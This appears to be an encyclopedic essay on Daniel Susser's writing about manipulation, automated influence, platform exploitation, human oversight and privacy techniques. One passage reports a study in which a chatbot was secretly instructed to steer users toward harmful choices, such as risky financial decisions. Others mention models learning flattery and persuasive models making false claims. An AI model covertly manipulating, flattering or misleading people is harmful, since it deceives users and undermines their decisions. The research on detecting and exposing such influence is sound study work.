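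Marcia Baron's view of manipulation offers a way to fix this problem with the account. According to Carroll and colleagues, she holds that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. On that view, the firm would count as a manipulator even without a secret plan.

Later writers have amended the definition in different ways. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, keep the hidden influence but drop the requirement that a person intend it, so that the definition covers influence that emerges from training, such as flattery that a model learned because people rewarded agreement. They define AI manipulation as a system covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) keeps intent, in much the same sense as Carroll and colleagues, but treats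 covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes misleads. Benn and Lazar (2022) argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that the objection from manipulation is stronger when it concerns social structures than when it concerns what one party does to another, and that the underlying problem is a crisis of legitimacy.

Klenk suspected that machines might only be able to influence people carelessly, because most of them couldn't grasp cause and effect, let alone what it is to have a reason. That view is harder to defend now that language models discuss reasons at length. The chatbot that Smith and colleagues built considered each message and chose a tactic before writing its reply. This was planning in Carroll and colleagues' sense, though Smith's team had instructed the chatbot to do it.

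For a system with no such orders, one could change the circumstances and see whether it finds new ways to influence people when the old ones stop working. If it does, it is behaving as if it plans to influence them. Carroll and colleagues suggest a test along these lines. Such a test could establish intent in their sense, but it would leave open whether that is the kind of intention the 2019 account needs.

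### Does targeted influence work?

Some sceptics think the debate doesn't matter because targeted advertising doesn't work. Susser and Vincent Grimaldi, a colleague at Penn State, examined this claim in *Measuring Automated Influence* (2021) and found mixed evidence. In one prominent study, advertisements matched to personality traits were nearly 50 per cent more effective than generic ones, but even these led to a purchase less than 1 per cent of the time. The study's advertisements reached over 3.5 million people, however, so even a small percentage can mean many purchases. Political targeting can backfire. Hersh and Schaffner found that advertisements aimed at born-again Christians could raise their support for a candidate but reduced support among other people by even more.

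Susser and Grimaldi argue that many ethical concerns don't depend on effectiveness in this sense. Collecting the data may violate privacy even if the advertisement fails, and useless advertisements still waste people's time. They ask researchers to find out whether people know that a system is targeting them and why, and whether they understand how it works. They also ask whether the system takes advantage of people's weaknesses, how hard it is to resist, and whether people feel used or exploited once they learn about it.

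The critics are right about privacy but only half right about autonomy. An advertisement can interfere with someone's thinking without selling anything, so sales are the wrong measure. But if it has no effect on anyone's thinking, it hasn't damaged anyone's autonomy. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* uses the evidence on advertising to challenge the claim that people have little or no control over such influence. This objection works better against popular talk of mind control, which Susser and Grimaldi also reject, than against the 2019 account, which requires only interference.

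Experiments with language models give more reason to doubt the emphasis on targeting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

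On the 2019 account, a model that changes minds by openly offering relevant and accurate information is persuading people. The false claims are the problem, although whether a model's error counts as deception again depends on intention. The results don't show that all targeting is acceptable, because tailoring a political argument is different from waiting until a teenager feels worthless to show them an advertisement.

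Smith and colleagues tested covert influence more directly. Their 488 American participants asked for advice from a chatbot that had secret instructions to push them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. An ordinary chat window was used by 250 of them. The other 238 saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply, followed by labels on manipulative messages, and could click to see the tactic and the hidden aim. Everyone rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's goal in the group with warnings.

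This is good evidence that exposing an influence weakens it, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would predict. Klenk could point to the shift that remained, but some of it may have happened before the warning appeared. Besides revealing a hidden influence, the warning told people that the chatbot could be manipulative, which gave them a reason to distrust it. A better test of the dispute over hiddenness would disclose the chatbot's aim from the start, in neutral words, and measure how far beliefs still moved. The chatbot wasn't personalised, so the experiment didn't test whether personal data would have made it more effective.

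The interface also had access to the chatbot's own plan, which a real one would lack. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an automated classifier's labels showed almost no agreement with theirs. An outside tool would have difficulty identifying manipulation from the conversation alone.

### When is it justified, and when should law forbid it?

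Covert influence can also serve good ends. In 2020, as health misinformation spread online, some researchers considered whether public health bodies could counter it with targeted messages. In *Ethical Considerations for Digitally Targeted Public Health Interventions*, Susser (2020) replied that people value making their own decisions even when they choose badly. Preventing a grave harm such as suicide can outweigh that value, but he wanted officials to treat such cases as exceptions.

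If officials do send targeted messages, Susser wants them to explain in each one who is behind it, why the recipient is seeing it, where to learn more and how to opt out. He asks for clear consent to the use of social media data, regular checks that the system isn't missing marginalised groups, and records that auditors can inspect. He would also judge each case by how severe the health risk is and how far officials can reduce the ethical problems.

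A message that met all of Susser's conditions for openness would hardly be hidden, so by his own account it would hardly be manipulation. The difficult cases are those where openness would defeat the message's purpose. Someone in a suicidal crisis, for example, might react badly to a notice explaining that software had identified them as suicidal. In the commentary, Susser allows an exception for such cases but doesn't say how much good a covert message must do to justify one.

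Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The techniques must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the harm must arise from a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a practice must meet all of these conditions to be banned.

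The ban is broader than the 2019 account in one respect, because a distorting effect can be enough without a distorting objective. It is still arguable whether "purposefully" covers systems that learn to manipulate, which is why *Strengthening the EU AI Act* tried to define intent for them. In other respects the ban is much narrower, because the Act requires a different decision and a significant harm, and the 2019 account requires neither. A system that secretly got people to eat better would therefore probably be lawful under this article.

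A harm threshold makes sense for an outright ban, since a ban on all hidden influence would cover much ordinary advertising. But the threshold also exempts many of the practices criticized in the 2019 papers. Susser's conditions for health messages suggest a milder rule for those cases, requiring companies to disclose who is trying to influence people and why, without anyone having to prove significant harm.

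Proof would remain difficult under either rule. The legal scholar Lauren Willis, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, points out that the usual test of how a reasonable person would react doesn't work when a company aims an advertisement at one person at one moment. Companies may also generate so many versions that they can't recover what a particular customer saw. Susser has proposed that health bodies store their messages and log who has seen them. Such records would help show what each person saw, and would be at least as useful for commercial advertising.

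## Platforms, automated decisions and data: Susser's other arguments

A law against hidden influence would not apply to a company that openly treats people badly. For example, Uber's automatic queuing of rides does not count as manipulation under the 2019 account, so anyone who still objects to it needs a different argument. Susser looks for such an argument in his later work on platforms.

### Markets and surveillance

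In *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets* (2022), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Susser and the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez start from two old arguments for markets. Milton and Rose Friedman argued that markets keep people free because customers can change shops and workers can change employers. Friedrich Hayek argued that markets are efficient because prices draw on knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no planner could collect. For much of the twentieth century the two arguments supported each other. People chose for themselves, and producers learned what to make from those choices.

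Brennan-Marquez and Susser think that platforms have brought the two aims into conflict. Companies such as Amazon and Uber can match buyers and sellers better when they know more about both. But the surveillance that makes the matching efficient also gives the companies power over the people they match. Those people also have fewer alternatives and find it harder to leave, because a platform becomes more useful as others join it.

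The argument from efficiency has also weakened. In 1965 the economist Oskar Lange described the market as a pre-electronic computing device that computers could replace. Brennan-Marquez and Susser accept that computers could do the market's calculations, but they see a harder problem in what the writer Evgeny Morozov calls "feedback infrastructure", a planner's way of finding out what people want as their wants change. Shoppers reveal this whenever they buy something. Without shopping, they would need another reason to report their wants accurately and keep the reports up to date. Daniel Saros proposes a public catalogue in which people register their needs in advance and earn discounts for predicting them well, but Brennan-Marquez and Susser point out that such rewards bring back something like a market.

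Platforms get the information by watching people. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl imagine a machine that uses someone's phone calls, photographs and searches to infer that they would like a Prius, then sends one to their door. This is a larger-scale version of the Orbitz problem in Susser's 2016 privacy paper.

If this continues, Brennan-Marquez and Susser fear an economy with neither markets nor freedom, which they call "platform feudalism". Governments could instead restore ordinary market capitalism through privacy and competition law, which is roughly what Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", wants. Or they could try "digital socialism", in which a democratic planning system allocates goods. But planners who can't get people to volunteer information may spy on them, which would also lead to feudalism.

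Brennan-Marquez and Susser are most interested in combining planning with markets. They argue that markets can protect privacy because buyers and sellers can coordinate through prices without knowing much about each other. So planning might provide food, housing, health care and education, which everyone needs to live autonomously, and markets might provide books, music and films, where people's choices reveal a lot about them. But this privacy depends on anonymous sales, which many markets no longer have. Amazon, for example, keeps a record of who bought which books. Health care also produces some of the most revealing records, whether planners or markets provide it. Dividing goods between planners and markets therefore does little for privacy without rules about who may keep the records.

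### Exploitation

Critics often say that technology companies exploit people. In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, a chapter in a Cambridge volume that Roessler co-edited (November 2025), Susser asks what the charge means and whether it is true. Karl Marx gave the best-known account of exploitation, in which employers take value their workers have created. Susser doesn't build on it, because it rests on the theory that labour alone creates value, which he thinks its critics have refuted, and because exploitation also happens outside work, such as in marriages. He uses the philosopher Matt Zwolinski's definition, in which exploiting someone wrongfully means taking advantage of them in an unfair or degrading way. Exploiters can usually do this because the other person lacks decent alternatives.

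Unfairness can lie in how two parties reach a deal, as when one deceives the other, or in the deal itself. A sweatshop owner may be honest about the wages and conditions, and the workers may knowingly accept them because they have no better offer. Both sides gain, but the owner takes more than a fair share of the surplus (the total gain from cooperating), even though he could afford to pay more.

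Susser doesn't think unfairness explains every case. For example, a hiker lost in the desert might meet a traveller who will sell him a spare bottle of water for $1,000. Nobody lies, and the hiker gains more from the deal than the seller, since his life is worth far more to him than $1,000. Allen Wood, with whom Susser had disagreed about manipulation, would say the seller degrades the hiker by treating his desperation as an opportunity.

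The hiker is a weaker example than Susser suggests. Alan Wertheimer, whom he cites, calls a division unfair when one party pays more than a hypothetical fair market price, and by that measure $1,000 for a bottle of water is plainly unfair. Susser's definition doesn't depend on the example, because unfairness alone is enough to meet it. But he needs a way to tell when a share is unfair, and he doesn't choose between Hillel Steiner's test of past injustice, John Roemer's test of background inequality and Wertheimer's test of a fair price.

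Gig work fits the definition best. Drivers told the legal scholar Veena Dubal that they struggled to understand how ride-hailing apps set their pay, or why two drivers earned different amounts for similar trips. "You've got it figured out, and then it all changes," one said. Susser considers this process unfair. He also thinks the terms are often unfair, because the companies charge high fees, pay nothing for the time between rides, and leave drivers to cover costs such as insurance and maintenance. He makes an exception for people who drive only for a little extra cash. Those who depend on the work may do so partly because Uber used investors' money to undercut its competitors and force them out of the market.

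Susser extends the argument to people who label training data for AI systems or remove violent material from social media. In an open letter to President Biden in May 2024, tech workers in Kenya described watching murders and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day. Many earned less than $2 an hour.

Personalised pricing is harder to judge. Suppose a gym spends $20 a month on each member, and three people would pay at most $60, $45 and $30 a month to join. If the gym has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $45. Two people join, the gym makes a $50 profit, and the keenest customer pays $15 less than she was willing to. The third person stays away, although he would have paid more than it costs to serve him. If the gym can instead charge each person their maximum, all three join and its profit rises to $75. Economists have traditionally called this efficient because everyone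 who values membership above its cost gets it, but the gym takes the entire gain.

Oren Bar-Gill, a legal scholar, argues that the result may not even be efficient. What people will pay depends on what they expect to get, and people who join gyms in January often misjudge that. Suppose the third customer would pay $30 only because he overestimates how often he will go, and membership is worth only $15 to him. If he pays $30, he loses $15, the gym gains $10, and together they are $5 worse off. A seller with enough data can look for people who make such mistakes and encourage the mistakes.

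Susser finds it plausible that personalised pricing exploits buyers, but less so if they know that prices are personal and can shop elsewhere. Jeffrey Moriarty holds that it exploits nobody under those conditions. Etye Steinberg disagrees, because he thinks personalised pricing is incompatible with treating people as equals.

The gym's customers are vulnerable in a different way from Uber's drivers. They may well have an alternative, such as a cheaper gym across the road, and just not know that they should look for it. Telling them the truth about prices would do much to solve their problem, whereas drivers who were told the truth about their pay would still be just as dependent on the app. Susser's definition covers both, but a regulator would need to treat them differently.

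It isn't clear who exploits whom in surveillance advertising. Many people need Google's or Microsoft's software for their jobs and can't realistically refuse its data collection, and Susser thinks it unfair to take advantage of that dependence. He then asks where the money comes from. If targeted advertising works, as Zuboff believes, the money comes from people whom advertisers steer into buying things. If it mostly fails, as Tim Hwang argues, the victims are the advertisers, who pay for useless predictions while the public benefits from free services. The evidence that Susser and Grimaldi had reviewed was mixed, so this part of the exploitation charge remains unsettled.

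The idea of exploitation covers cases that complaints about surveillance and discrimination miss. An app could collect no more data than it needed, treat workers of every race and sex alike, and still pay all of them too little. Critics can also use the idea to answer companies that say users agree to the terms and gain from them, as Zuckerberg did in defending targeted advertisements. Susser replies that a deal can be voluntary, good for both parties and still wrong. After a hurricane, someone may gladly pay an exorbitant price for a generator, but the seller still wrongs the buyer if he could have offered decent terms and chose not to.

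Companies have a better reply. Someone who sells a spare generator at a shocking price does more for the neighbours than someone who keeps one in the garage, yet on Susser's account only the seller exploits anyone. It is odd that helping a little is worse than not helping at all. Susser can show that the buyer deserved a better deal, but he doesn't explain why people who have no duty to make an offer must make a fair one if they do.

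In defence of price gougers and sweatshop owners, Chris Meyers points out that they didn't create the desperate conditions and only add an option. This defence works less well for Uber, because it helped to remove its workers' other options.

Because people gain even from bad deals, a government that bans a bad job without replacing it may leave the people who held it worse off. Susser therefore wants governments that restrain exploiters, for instance with labour standards, to give exploited people more options as well. A basic income would do this for workers, and rules that made it easier to switch platforms would do it for users. Stronger competition law could both weaken the companies and give people more alternatives to them.

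### Human oversight of automated decisions

People who worry about automated decisions often ask for a "human in the loop". In *Strange Loops* (2019), Brennan-Marquez, Susser and Karen Levy, an information scientist at Cornell, use the phrase for systems in which a machine first sorts the cases and a person then has real influence over what happens in particular ones. They distinguish this real influence from the appearance of it, which gives four combinations, since a system can have either, both or neither.

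| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| A person seems to be involved | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk reads out a decision that they can't change |
| Only a machine seems to be involved | Faux automation: workers transcribe receipts that customers think software is reading | Full automation: a machine openly draws lottery numbers |

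Designers call a feature "skeuomorphic" when it imitates an older object, such as the shutter click on a phone that has no shutter. The clerk in the table resembles staff at Connecticut's motor vehicle office, who used to turn away drivers whose insurance cards were on their phones. A driver dealing with a person expects to be able to argue, but the clerk has no power to make an exception.

Google's Duplex, an assistant that books appointments by telephone, involved both kinds of mismatch. Its designers gave it pauses and "mm-hmm"s so that people would take it for a human. Google later admitted that humans had started about a quarter of the calls and had stepped into about 15 per cent of those that the assistant began.

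Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that such mismatches misdirect complaints. Someone who thinks software removed their post may blame automation when a human moderator made the mistake. People also reveal things to a machine that they would keep from a stranger. Customers of the expenses app Expensify, for example, learned that workers had been reading their receipts. A company that hides its workers also hides how it treats them, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite an estimate that people who did such tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned about $2 an hour on average.

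They don't condemn every mismatch, since an elderly patient might be happier with a care robot that seems human. But the public can't weigh that benefit against the deception without knowing that the deception exists. This problem is more pressing now than in 2019, because language models can pass for human in far more conversations.

A legal requirement for human involvement therefore achieves little unless it specifies what the human must be able to do. European guidelines from 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a firm can't escape the rules on fully automated decisions by adding someone who routinely approves the results. *Strange Loops* gives a reason to go further and require organisations to tell people truthfully who is deciding.

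However, people can find it hard to use the authority they are given. A loan officer, for example, may be entitled to overrule a credit score but almost never do it. Züger and colleagues (2025), who studied automated lending, found that discussions of the human in the loop hardly ever draw on evidence about the conditions in which these people work.

One of those conditions is time. In *Decision Time* (2022), Susser argues that debates about automated decisions concentrate on the data that goes in and the verdict that comes out, and neglect speed. He distinguishes four aspects of it:

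- **Duration** is how long a decision takes. A message that reads "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" looks like a threat until later posts show that the sender's friend had lured him to a surprise party.
- **Timing** is when the system steps in. A filter that checks posts before anyone sees them prevents offences instead of punishing them, but it also enforces a badly written rule perfectly.
- **Frequency** is how often the system judges someone. Credit agencies used to update scores roughly once a month and now do so constantly, so each misstep counts at once and people have less time to correct course.
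- **Lived time** is how all this feels to the person on the receiving end, who needs time to understand a decision before learning from it or challenging it.

Slowing down also has drawbacks. A moderator who waits for context will spare the party guest, but will also leave real threats online for longer. Constant credit scoring penalizes borrowers sooner for a missed payment, but could also reward them sooner for a recovery. Susser accepts that speed can bring great benefits, but he gives no general rule for deciding when they outweigh the harms.

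He is more definite about automation's hidden drawbacks. An organisation that automates its decisions and then has to hear appeals may only have moved the work to another stage. Social media companies found this out when users demanded a way to contest the removal of their posts. Incentives can also favour speed from the start. When Indiana automated its welfare enrolment, its contract made the call centres' response time a key measure of performance, but not the accuracy of their decisions.

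Organisations may also reserve careful review for people who matter to them. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed that Facebook sent doubtful posts by politicians and celebrities to better-trained staff before removing anything, but handled ordinary users' posts faster and less carefully. Some lenders fit devices that can disable a car as soon as the borrower misses a payment, mainly in cars bought by people with poor credit.

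Together, the two papers suggest that an oversight rule should cover reviewers' time as well as their authority. A reviewer who is free to change the decision but has only thirty seconds for each file may be little more use than the clerk who can't change it. The rule should also cover who gets the slower review, because otherwise the people with the least power to complain may go without it.

### Differential privacy and synthetic data

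Some technical methods are meant to let researchers learn from data without exposing the people it describes. One such method, differential privacy, adds random noise to the results of database queries, so that the results would be nearly the same with or without any one person's record. A number called the "privacy loss" sets how close the results must be, and a smaller loss requires more noise. Each query reveals a little more, so whoever runs the system sets a "budget" for the total privacy loss across all queries.

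Differential privacy addresses a weakness in older methods, which mostly removed names and other identifying details. Statisticians at the US Census Bureau reconstructed individual records from the bureau's published tables and linked them to commercial data. According to Cummings and Sarathy (2024), many experts consider differential privacy the "gold standard", while others think it is hard to use in practice.

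Seeman and Susser (2024), in *Between Privacy and Utility*, call differential privacy a major advance but worry that organisations will use it to excuse harmful uses of data. They imagine a hospital that studies a rare genetic disease and publishes results protected by this method. A life insurer combines the results with data on consumer spending, works out who probably has the disease and raises their premiums. The company that ran the system can truthfully say that it worked, because the insurer could have drawn much the same conclusions without the hospital's results, but the patients still face higher premiums. In a similar real case, American Express cut a customer's credit because he shopped like people who didn't pay their bills on time.

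Differential privacy also starts from data that someone has already collected or decided to collect, and so draws attention away from whether they should collect it at all. The privacy budget tends to favour the people who use the data. Researchers can calculate exactly how much accuracy they lose by adding noise, but the risk to patients stays abstract. The Census Bureau first decided how accurate its statistics had to be and then looked for the smallest privacy loss that allowed it.

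Asking people for consent doesn't solve this. American privacy policy has relied on notice and consent since the Fair Information Practices of 1973, whose history Susser has traced. People already struggle with ordinary privacy notices, and few could say how much privacy loss they would accept. To answer, even an expert would need to know how unusual their own record was, which depends on the other records in the database.

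Defenders of differential privacy can reply that it was never supposed to do all this. Cynthia Dwork, one of its inventors, acknowledges that statistics can harm people who aren't in the database. Seeman and Susser agree, so their dispute is with anyone who presents the mathematics as a complete answer. Much of their criticism would apply to any security measure, since securing files doesn't settle whether they should exist. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) adds techniques such as differential privacy to the factors Nissenbaum's theory uses to judge a flow of information, and tests the idea on the US census. Under this approach, an organisation would have to justify the flow of information as well as the noise added to the data.

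Synthetic data is made up of computer-generated records that imitate the statistical patterns in real ones. In *Synthetic Health Data*, Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024) recognize its appeal to medical researchers. Real health records put patients' privacy at risk, may represent some groups poorly, and are hard to obtain for rare conditions. Researchers could share synthetic records more widely and generate extra ones for groups underrepresented in the real ones.

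But the artificial records are generated from real ones, and a generator can reproduce an unusual patient's details almost unchanged. It can also copy biases from its source or add errors of its own. Susser, Schiff and colleagues list privacy, accuracy and fairness among the remaining problems, along with new difficulties for regulators. The twelve co-authors argue that solving these problems might require involving patients in building and evaluating the datasets and designing the safeguards, even though detachment from patients is often seen as the main virtue of synthetic data. This is close to Susser's 2016 view that people should have a part in how others interpret them. Such participation is harder to arrange with synthetic data, because patients can't correct records that don't describe real people, and those harmed by a biased dataset may never have contributed to it.

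All of this work concerns harms from systems that organisations already use or could soon adopt. Susser does not appear to have publicly stated a view on catastrophic risk from AI.
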